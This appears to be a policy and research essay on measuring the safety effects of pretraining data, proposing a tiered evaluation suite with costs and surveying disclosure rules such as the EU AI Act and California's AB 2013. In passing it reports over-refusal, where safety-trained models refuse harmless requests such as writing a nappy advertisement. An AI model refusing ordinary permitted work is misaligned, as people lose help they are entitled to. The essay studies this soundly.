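Trhlik and colleagues tested whether toxic sentences in the training text make a model more biased. They trained one model without the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had flagged as toxic or hateful, and a control model without an equal number of non-toxic sentences. Both models did slightly worse on tests of grammar and world knowledge, but bias fell much more in the first, so having less text cannot explain the whole improvement. They also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, which slightly improved performance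 but reduced bias surprisingly little.

They report these results as training curves, without exact values, and they recommend BabyLMs only for exploring ideas that researchers then check on larger models. Still, a team that credits a filter with a safety gain needs a control like theirs. This control requires an extra training run, which takes far more compute than any of the tests.

A bias score of 50 can also be misleading, because a model that has learned nothing about stereotypes shows no preference either. Across nine BabyLMs, the average bias score rose with performance (correlation 0.83), and some of the weakest models had too little word knowledge to show bias. The two bias tests agreed only to a limited extent. A suite should therefore report them separately, alongside the capability score.

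The first tier could consist of four tests:

- CrowS-Pairs
- StereoSet
- BBQ's ambiguous questions, with a record of whether each wrong answer follows the stereotype
- a test of hazardous biology that scores the full text of each answer, as O'Brien and colleagues did

The biology test could yield a second measure at no extra cost. In their capability tests, Magnusson and colleagues added up the probabilities a model gave to all the answer options, right and wrong, and suggested that a high total may show exposure to the subject. A small model might show this exposure to hazardous biology before it could choose the right answers.

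If the four tests together contain 10,000 questions with four options each, they add about 0.03% to the compute of a 400M-1x run. Testing all 50 recipes would then take about 25 minutes of GPU time and cost about a dollar.

Running this tier on every recipe also makes the team less likely to discard a safer recipe before testing its safety. The team could give eight of the ten places in the next round to the most capable recipes. The other two could go to the recipes with the best safety results among those that narrowly missed the top eight.

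Publishing the biology scores might show a malicious group which dataset to train on. This risk seems small for public datasets, because a group that can afford to pretrain a capable model can also afford to compare datasets, and leaderboards that include MMLU's virology questions already reveal something similar. Publishers of open-weight models have the most to gain from the scores. A reasonable compromise is to keep the questions private, publish only whether a dataset scores above, near or below a reference dataset, and give the exact figures to its creators. A list of the documents from which a model learned the most hazardous biology would be much more dangerous than the scores, and nobody should publish one.

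### Written completions from the finalists

In the second tier, the ten finalists write text and a judge model scores it. Srikantha and colleagues estimate that TriEval, one option for this tier, takes only about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. But when they tested four chat models, it barely separated them on toxicity or bias. All four refused all of the team's 30 toxic requests, and none showed any bias on 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in the group they mentioned. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

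TriEval's scoring rules would also work badly for base models. The program searches each reply for words that suggest a refusal, including "harmful" and "inappropriate", and scores any reply containing one as almost non-toxic without consulting the judge. A base model could therefore write an abusive paragraph containing the word "harmful" and pass. If the judge returns no number, the program records 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the most toxic. In the truthfulness test, the program takes the first letter of the reply as the answer, so Claude Haiku, which replied in full sentences, scored 0%. These faults are easy to fix, but in a standard suite they would affect every team's results in the same way and might go unnoticed for longer.

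JB-Completions, a set of unfinished harmful texts from Maini and colleagues, is a better starting point because it suits base models. Li, Tang and colleagues used it to compare three base models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary text from FineWeb-Edu and the second on the same text with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of up to about 100 words. The third model's data also had a hint with each verdict about how neighbouring passages were connected.

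| Training text | Harmful completions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.89% |
| With safety verdicts | 2.92% |
| With safety verdicts and hints | 1.01% |

Part of the improvement probably comes from the models learning to stop writing after an "unsafe" verdict, because an end-of-text marker followed each such verdict in the training text. The ordinary text would have ranked higher on capability alone. After post-training, the model trained on it averaged 47.6% on six knowledge and common-sense benchmarks, compared with 46.8% for the model trained with verdicts.

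By the usual sample-size formula, detecting the difference between 9.89% and 2.92% takes about 190 prompts per model, and detecting the difference between 2.92% and 1.01% takes about 820. Ordinary filters will probably produce smaller differences, so the second tier could use 5,000 unfinished harmful texts, along with 5,000 harmless sentence openings to test for toxic output.

The suite would also have to use the same judge and text-generation settings for every model. On the same kind of test, Maini and colleagues' own standard model, also with 1.7 billion parameters, produced harmful completions 44% of the time. Its different training data and longer training run may explain some of the gap between 44% and 9.89%, but differences in scoring could also contribute.

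The judge could be quite small. Qwen3Guard, an open-weight safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, correctly labelled 91.3% of unsafe replies and 96.4% of safe ones in tests by Li, Tang and colleagues. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.1% and 93.5%. But even Qwen3Guard raises too many false alarms when harm is rare. If a model's true rate of harmful completions were 2.92%, the classifier would flag about 6.2% of its texts, and more than half of the flags would be wrong. It may make more errors on text from small models, because the replies in these tests came from a fluent model with 72 billion parameters.

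Based on the Pythia timings, writing and scoring 10,000 completions would take at most about 37 minutes of GPU time per finalist, even with an 8-billion-parameter judge. Testing all ten would take about six hours and cost $15.

### A fixed round of post-training for the last few

A base model's good safety results may not carry over to the chatbot built from it. The model trained with verdicts lost its advantage when Li, Tang and colleagues gave it ordinary post-training, which contained no verdicts. In three tests of whether its refusals held up under adversarial pressure, it gave harmful help 22%, 60% and 65% of the time, compared with 21%, 36% and 64% for the model trained on ordinary text. The lower rate of harmful completions persisted only when the post-training examples also contained verdicts.

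A suite therefore needs a third tier that tests models after post-training. *Safety Mid-Training*, by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), provides a useful template. They tested models before post-training and again after training on each of three fixed sets of about 10,000 examples. One set contained only safety examples, one only general examples, and one half of each. They used nine safety benchmarks with up to 300 prompts each, but excluded two from their main averages because some of the training data came from the same sources as those benchmarks.

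Their aim was to test a new training stage in which a base model learns to reason about safety and general tasks together. For comparison, they also trained copies of the same base models on data from *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with:

| Extra data before post-training | After the half-and-half set | After the general-only set |
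|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 12.4% | 37.1% |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 12.3% | 28.0% |
| Zhao and colleagues' data | 8.9% | 11.2% |

The *Safety Pretraining* data helped when the post-training included safety examples and appeared to hurt when it did not. The same reversal occurred in models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

However, the comparison is flawed because the model with no extra data learned from post-training examples it had written itself, while the two models with data from earlier studies learned from examples written by another model. When the model with no extra data learned from examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, it complied with 37.3% of harmful requests after the general-only set, almost the same as the *Safety Pretraining* model. The apparent harm from the *Safety Pretraining* data may therefore come from the different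 examples. A standard suite would have to give every model the same examples.

In the third tier, the team could post-train each of the last three models twice, once on data that includes refusals and once on data that doesn't. It would test both versions, then train the one with refusals a little further on school mathematics and test it again, since that step revealed differences between datasets in Maini and colleagues' experiment.

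Each test should measure refusals of harmless requests as well as compliance with harmful ones. When Zhao and colleagues used only unsafe prompts in their new training stage, compliance with harmful requests fell to zero, but refusals of harmless requests rose sharply. The finished *Safety Pretraining* model has a milder form of this problem. In one example from Li, Tang and colleagues, it declined to write an advertisement for nappies.

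Teams could still tune their data to the suite's prompts without making their models any safer. A leaderboard host could make this harder by keeping some prompts secret and replacing them every year. It would run each new set on a few reference models to keep old and new results comparable. Automated searches for better data should have access only to the first tier, and should use its results as limits that a recipe must meet, not as a score to maximise. The later tiers would then remain an independent check.

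Post-training two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens each, with three rounds of testing, takes about 29 GPU hours. All three models together take 86 GPU hours and cost $215. The post-training could use less compute. Zhao and colleagues post-trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one of their sets in about 40 minutes on four GPUs, and an 8-billion-parameter model in less than two hours. But they started from Qwen3 models, which had been trained on far more text than a 7B-1x run provides. A model trained on less text might need more examples before it can follow instructions.

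### The price of the whole suite

People still need to read some of the replies. Zhao and colleagues had three other models check their judge on a sample of 500 prompts, and these models agreed with the judge 98.1% of the time on average. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when harm is rare, because if 5% of replies are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless is right 95% of the time. Judge models may also make the same mistakes as each other.

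Suppose that two people read 300 flagged replies in every round of testing, that each reply takes them a minute, and that they earn $20 an hour. Each round then costs $200. The second tier has ten rounds and the third has nine:

| Tier | Models | Training time | GPU time for the suite | GPU cost | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood tests | 50 at 400M-1x | 1,300 hours | 25 minutes | $1 | $0 |
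| Written completions | 10 at 1B-1x | 2,400 hours | 6 hours | $15 | $2,000 |
| Fixed post-training | 3 at 7B-1x | 11,100 hours | 86 hours | $215 | $1,800 |

The suite adds about 0.6% to the GPU bill. Including the readers, it costs just over $4,000, or 11% of what the team spends on training. This total excludes extra seeds and the one-off costs of writing the prompts, building the software and paying experts to check the biology questions. If many teams shared the suite, each would pay only a small part of those one-off costs.

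This price covers only English. Trhlik and colleagues used bias and performance tests specific to English, and they describe the versions in other languages as very limited. Li, Tang and colleagues also trained their models only on English text. Translating the prompts would not be enough, because stereotypes differ between countries and a judge may be less accurate in another language. At the same rates, each additional language would add another $3,800 for readers, plus the cost of new prompts. Until someone pays for that work, every published result should be labeled "English" so that nobody assumes it applies to a multilingual dataset.

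### Trying the suite on existing models

A host could test the suite without pretraining any models. Magnusson and colleagues released models covering 25 recipes, and they point out that new evaluations on these models need "little extra compute". They also suggest using the models to find tests that are sensitive at these sizes.

In the first tier, the host could test one 150-million-parameter model and all three 1-billion-parameter models for each recipe. At six minutes per result, the average in *Signal and Noise*, running four tests on these 100 models would take 40 GPU hours. Collecting completions from the 75 larger models would take at most 46 hours. Post-training one larger model per recipe on both sets of examples would take about 150 hours, and testing the post-trained models another 46. The total is about 280 GPU hours, or $700, plus the cost of readers.

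The recipes include versions of Dolma, a mixed public dataset, with and without its Reddit posts, and versions of DCLM-Baseline filtered to different degrees for educational value. By comparing these versions, the trial would also help show whether ordinary filtering decisions affect safety.

For each safety test, the host could calculate the noise and the spread, which Magnusson and colleagues use to explain a benchmark's reliability. Noise is the average standard deviation between seeds of the same recipe, and spread is the standard deviation between the recipes' average scores. If the spread is no larger than the noise in the 1-billion-parameter models, the test can't rank these recipes.

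That could mean the test is poor or the recipes are equally safe. To find out which, the host could run the test on models already known to differ, such as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models for the biology questions. If the test can't separate those either, the host should remove it from the suite. If it can, the host could keep the test for finalists, where it would still catch an unusually bad recipe.

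A test also has to work on small models to earn a place in the first tier. The host could check this by using the 150-million-parameter models to predict the order of the 1-billion-parameter models. Random guessing would give a decision accuracy of 50% on average, but the result could be quite far from 50% by chance, because the 300 pairs come from only 25 recipes. For $n$ recipes in random order, the standard deviation is

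$$\sqrt{\frac{2n+5}{18\,n(n-1)}}$$

With 25 recipes this is about 7 percentage points, so random rankings would score between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time. A score below 64% is therefore not good evidence that a test does better than chance on small models. The host should move such a test to a later tier if it works on larger models and drop it otherwise.

The host should also compare the ranking of the base models with their ranking after post-training. If a test of completions doesn't predict which finished models comply with harmful requests, developers who release only chatbots should ignore its results and rely on the third tier, but the results are still useful to developers who release base models.

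Magnusson and colleagues tested these models only for capability, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested them for safety. A trial on this collection could show which safety tests are too noisy to use. The largest models have 1 billion parameters, so the trial could not show whether a ranking at that size holds for a model a hundred times larger. It would also leave questions open about other languages, since the recipes are based mostly on English text.

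## Proposals to require safety reporting with dataset releases

A shared suite would make safety tests easy to run, but a team that feared a bad result could still decline to run them. Leaderboards, conferences or governments could require a safety report with the release of a dataset or a model trained on it. They could require a description of the data, a measurement of its text, or a measurement of models trained on it. Most existing rules require only a description.

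### What a rule could demand

A description covers where the text came from and how the dataset's makers processed it, such as by removing adult websites with a blocklist. Writing one takes only staff time and can expose obvious problems, but two teams can describe very different filters in the same words.

A publisher can measure the text of a dataset, for example by reporting the share of pages that a named classifier labels toxic. Suppose the publisher runs a 0.6-billion-parameter classifier over 10,000 random pages of 1,000 tokens each. This takes about a minute of GPU time at the speed at which DCLM trains its smallest models. If the classifier flags 2% of the pages, the margin of error is under 0.3 percentage points, and anyone who can download the dataset can repeat the count. However, *Safety Pretraining* showed that the count does not reliably predict how a model will behave.

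A measurement of trained models gives a safety outcome, such as the rate of harmful completions, for models trained on the data in a stated way. It is the most informative of the three, and the most expensive because it requires training models. A team that ran data ablations already has such models, and any other team could train three at DCLM's smallest scale for about $195. Models of that size would be adequate for likelihood-scored tests but not for tests of refusal.

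### Contests, datasheets and conferences

DCLM already requires entrants to report how much their text overlaps with the test questions, though not for safety reasons. Li and colleagues supply a tool for this that counts the tokens in shared runs of ten or more. Entrants must also document the key components of their submission. The contest's general rules do not mention toxic text or personal data.

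One of those rules would be a good model for safety reporting. Under it, entrants should make their dataset, or the code that reproduces it, freely available. Li and colleagues may still accept an entry that does not comply, but they mark it on the leaderboard. A host could treat missing safety results the same way, which would put some pressure on entrants without driving them away.

DCLM's predecessor, a contest for datasets of captioned images, went further. Its organisers used a checklist to ask entrants who brought their own images which safety steps they had taken, such as blurring faces and filtering explicit pictures. They reserved the right to run their own safety code on the data and to disqualify entries that fell short, though they did not define the standard. They also blurred faces by default in the images they supplied to all entrants, which lowered average performance from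 0.301 to 0.298 in one comparison. Blurring the images for everyone put no entrant at a disadvantage, whereas an entrant deciding alone might have refused to accept even that small drop.

BabyLM, the annual contest from which Trhlik and colleagues took their small models, requires a datasheet, a structured document that states what a dataset contains and where it came from. Entrants who train on their own corpus must describe its composition and provide a download link (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The organisers have also detoxified the official corpus. Models trained on the old version had produced hate speech in conversation, and Trhlik and colleagues had found that version more toxic than BERT's training text.

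Entrants may still replace the detoxified corpus with other text, and the call does not require them to measure the replacement's toxicity. It does require them to upload their models, including up to 28 checkpoints saved during training, so the organisers could test these for toxicity without asking entrants for anything more.

Some dataset makers set their own conditions for including a source. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, present a collection with 36 billion tokens of Dutch text and larger amounts of English and code. They include a source only if it is useful, its licence permits commercial use, and it does not contain a large amount of harmful or biased data. They leave out Reddit and most of Common Crawl, partly for the third reason. This third condition is sensible, but it has no numerical threshold that another team could apply to its own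 sources.

Datasheets often acknowledge harmful content without measuring it. In the *FineWeb Datasheet*, Hugging Face acknowledges that "a significant number of documents" in the finished dataset could count as toxic or harmful, but it does not estimate the share. Readers therefore cannot tell whether FineWeb contains more or less of this material than a rival dataset. The datasheet does link to the models from FineWeb's ablations, which outsiders could test.

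It also links to a description of the dataset in Croissant, a machine-readable format. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring a Croissant file in 2025 for new datasets submitted to its datasets track. A program can check that such a file is complete, but not whether a statement about harm is true.

Voluntary documents are often missing altogether. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis which found that only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for a model. The figure is only a rough indication for datasets, which may be better or worse documented than models.

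### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers data from every stage of training.

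On the form, providers give descriptions and a few rough quantities. They report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They also list the websites they scraped the most content from and describe in general terms how they removed illegal material. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges instead of precise figures on size, composition and origin.

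The treatment of filtering is a bigger obstacle for anyone comparing data recipes. The Commission does not count a filtered version of a collection as a new dataset, so if one provider applied a strict toxicity filter to a Common Crawl snapshot and another applied almost none, both would list the same snapshot. They would have to indicate their general approach to selecting text, but the Commission lets them keep the precise method confidential to protect trade secrets.

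Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that they used. Smaller datasets can also matter a great deal, as in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the influential synthetic documents were only about 1% of the training text. A provider that downloaded a public collection of that relative size could cover it in a general description without naming it.

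The California Legislature passed a similar law, *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), or AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* now requires developers to post documentation about their training data before offering a generative AI system to Californians, even if the system is free. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it applies to individuals and government agencies as well as companies.

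The documentation must cover twelve kinds of information. According to the law firm ECJ, these include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain consumer information or synthetic data, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. A developer would thus have to disclose that it had filtered out toxic text, but not how much remained or how the model behaved afterwards.

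Neither law applies to a group that publishes only a dataset. According to Perkins Coie, AB 2013 defines a developer as someone who makes or substantially modifies an AI system or service for public use. In the EU, a model's provider must list the public datasets it used, but the creators of those datasets don't have to supply anything. Hugging Face had to publish a summary for its model SmolLM3, but would not have had to publish one if it had released only the FineWeb dataset.

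Chinese standards go beyond asking for a description of the data. TC260-003, a technical document issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, requires providers of generative AI services to have people inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data. At least 96% must be free of the listed risks, which include political content and discrimination. The document also sets pass marks for the finished service's answers. It applies to service providers, so it also does not cover a dataset published on its own.

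| Rule | Who must comply | Description of data | Measurement of text | Measurement of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Entrants | Key components | Overlap with test questions | Mostly capability |
| DCLM's predecessor | Entrants with their own images | Safety steps taken | Organisers may run safety checks | Mostly capability |
| BabyLM 2026 | Entrants with their own corpus | Composition | None | Language tasks |
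| EU template | Providers of general-purpose models | Sources, processing, removal of illegal content | Broad size ranges | None |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems | Twelve kinds of information | Rough amounts of data | None |
| China's TC260-003 | Providers of generative AI services | Sources | Sample with a pass mark | Tests of the finished service |

None of these rules requires a dataset's creators to report how safe a model trained on their data turned out to be.

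### What happened when summaries became compulsory

The EU's duty applied to new models from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Researchers can therefore compare how developers behaved before and after penalties became possible. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the legal duty. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The number had risen to 39 by August 7, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 in early December. Enforcement probably helped, though developers also released many new models during the year. The lab counted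 46 other models that seemed to need a summary but had none, so the share with a summary was about 63%, slightly lower than in August.

The summaries were often vague. Blankvoort and colleagues grade them on up to 242 separate points, such as whether a provider has given its contact details. They gave the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models 93% for transparency and Microsoft's Phi-4 33%. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". In August, the lab found that Microsoft had written that it "may" use a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The lab also noted that xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its summary for Grok.

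A low grade from Blankvoort and colleagues does not prove that a provider broke the law, because they count optional fields as if they were compulsory. They leave fields that do not apply out of the score, which helps a company such as Bria AI that trains only on licensed data and has little to disclose. The grades cover a document's clarity and completeness, but not its accuracy, which outsiders usually can't judge.

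Still, the experience suggests that if a safety rule required only descriptions, developers would publish more documents, but many would be of little use for choosing between datasets.

### Who could enforce a stronger rule

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) uses food labels to show why a disclosure rule needs checks. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Requiring a safety figure with each dataset isn't enough if nobody verifies it, and dataset safety is far harder to measure than vitamin content.

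Leaderboard hosts are in the best position to verify results. They fix the training recipe, which makes the results comparable, and they can run the tests themselves. BabyLM's organisers already release hidden tasks shortly before the deadline, which leaves entrants little time to tune their data to those tasks. But hosts can only impose requirements on teams that choose to enter.

A conference can make a safety table a condition of acceptance, which gives any team that wants to publish there a strong reason to provide one. However, reviewers can't easily retrain a model to check the table, and the dataset may have been online for months by the time they see it. Conferences are therefore better suited to requiring authors to release their ablation models along with the data, so that others can check the results later.

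Almost all datasets are released through hosting sites. FineWeb, DCLM's pool of web text and the GPT-NL corpus are all on Hugging Face, which could prominently display an empty safety field on the page of every dataset that lacks results. Hugging Face has a conflict of interest because it publishes FineWeb and would be policing its own dataset, but having an outside group run the tests would largely solve this. Displaying an empty field is probably a better option than banning untested datasets, since a site that banned them might lose them to another site.

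Funders reach fewer teams, but they can set a safety reporting requirement before a project starts and pay for the work. They are therefore the natural choice to enforce it among academic groups, which could otherwise object that the requirement was unfunded.

Only governments can compel disclosure from a company that keeps its data private and enters no contests, and their enforcement powers vary widely. The European Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance with the summaries. California's law does not name an enforcement agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They add that the state government has little expertise in AI.

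A leaderboard is the best place to start requiring safety reporting, because its host can compare datasets under the same conditions and change the rules if they work badly in the first year. Governments could then require the same measurements from developers who don't submit to leaderboards.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

The EU's training data summaries offer some evidence that small teams can handle a reporting requirement. On the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, small open developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative earn the highest grades, while most of the summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, concludes that well-funded laboratories should be able to meet the requirement too.

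But writing a summary is much easier than testing models, so this reply does not settle the matter for a stricter rule. A fairer rule would scale the duty to what a team has already done. A team that publishes a dataset without training any models would have to measure only the text, while a team that advertises capability scores would have to publish safety results for the same models. The second requirement seems reasonable, since the models already exist and testing them costs little compared with training them. The Commission has made a similar concession to small companies, which may list the top 5% of scraped websites or 1,000, whichever is fewer, while larger companies list the top 10%.

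Box-ticking is a real danger when people can answer in prose, as Phi-4's summary and FineWeb's "significant number" show. Requiring a figure, along with the classifier, version and threshold used, leaves less room for evasion. Teams could still pick the most flattering classifier, so whoever sets the rule must also choose the classifier. Shen and colleagues stress how hard it is to verify statements about data by examining a finished model. Public datasets mostly avoid this problem because a sceptic can download a sample and run the same classifier.

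Accurate results can also change nothing. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can correct or introduce bias during training. This is a good argument for measuring models as well as datasets, but developers who care only about capability may still ignore the results.

**Penalising open releases.** A contest or hosting site can impose duties only on people who share their data, so the whole burden would fall on the developers who share most. They might respond by publishing less. The EU template covers closed models too, but it similarly requires more detail about public data than about commercially licensed data. A provider must name and link to large public datasets, while for licensed data it need only tick boxes for whether it has any and of what type. The AI Accountability Lab's grades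 partly reflect how much easier it is to be candid about data that is already public.

Reporting measurements of models could reduce this imbalance. A company that will not reveal its data recipe could still report that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the data wrote harmful completions 4% of the time under a standard test. That figure would give competitors very little help in copying the recipe, so the trade-secret argument is much stronger against requiring detailed descriptions than against requiring safety results. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on descriptions. Regulators would need some confidential access to the models to check the figures.

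Shen and colleagues warn that complying with AB 2013 can expose developers to copyright or privacy lawsuits, and that some may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. Suppose full disclosure raises a developer's chance of losing a $10 million copyright case by one percentage point. The expected cost is $100,000, forty times the maximum penalty for a single violation, so the developer would save money by not disclosing unless a court counted many violations. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, even a 10% chance of a €15 million fine would outweigh the added lawsuit risk.

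A safety result reveals less about copyright than a list of sources does, but it creates another legal risk. If a model later harms someone, a published table showing that the dataset did badly would be evidence that its creators knew about the problem. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring courts from treating an honest, timely report as proof of negligence, though they would need to withhold the protection from teams that hid or misreported a result. Leaderboards and conferences can't grant legal protection, which may limit how candid companies are with them.

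### Reporting a result or passing a threshold

A reporting requirement penalizes publishers who don't disclose safety results, while a threshold penalizes those whose results are bad. Thresholds are attractive because they don't rely on anyone reading the reports. A reporting requirement works only if developers care about the results when they choose datasets, or if it applies to all competing publishers and causes those with bad results to lose users.

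Under China's 96% threshold, chance can decide whether a dataset near the limit passes. If 4.1% of a dataset's items were unacceptable, just over the 4% limit, a random sample of 4,000 would still pass about 39% of the time. A provider that could draw three samples and submit the best would have a 77% chance of passing. A dataset with 3.9% unacceptable items, tested on a single sample, would fail about 36% of the time. A team that had to report the percentage, the sample size and every sample it drew would gain much less from drawing again.

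A large dataset can also pass while containing a great deal of unacceptable text. A dataset the size of FineWeb (15 trillion tokens) that barely met a 96% standard would contain 600 billion tokens of unacceptable text, assuming the unacceptable items were of average length. That is more than twice the number of tokens used in a training run at DCLM's largest scale.

A threshold also imposes one answer to a question that researchers dispute. The mixtures of ordinary web text and 4chan posts that Li, Chen and colleagues tested would probably fail any limit on toxic text, although some led to less toxic models after post-training. Safety researchers need such datasets as controls, and a strict rule without an exemption would stop them from sharing the data. Under a duty to report, they could release a mixture with separate safety results for the base and post-trained models.

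The AI Act sets a looser threshold, requiring training data for high-risk systems, such as those used in health care, to be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Shen and colleagues consider this requirement hard to satisfy because of phrases such as "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the requirement will not apply until at least December 2027.

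Strict limits are easier to defend for material that nobody may lawfully distribute, such as child sexual abuse material. Nobody disputes that less of it is better, and a dataset's creators should remove whatever they find instead of reporting a rate. For toxicity, bias and compliance with harmful requests, a duty to report is the better first step. The reports would show how widely ordinary datasets differ on each outcome, which a regulator would need to know to set a limit that was neither trivial nor impossible to meet.
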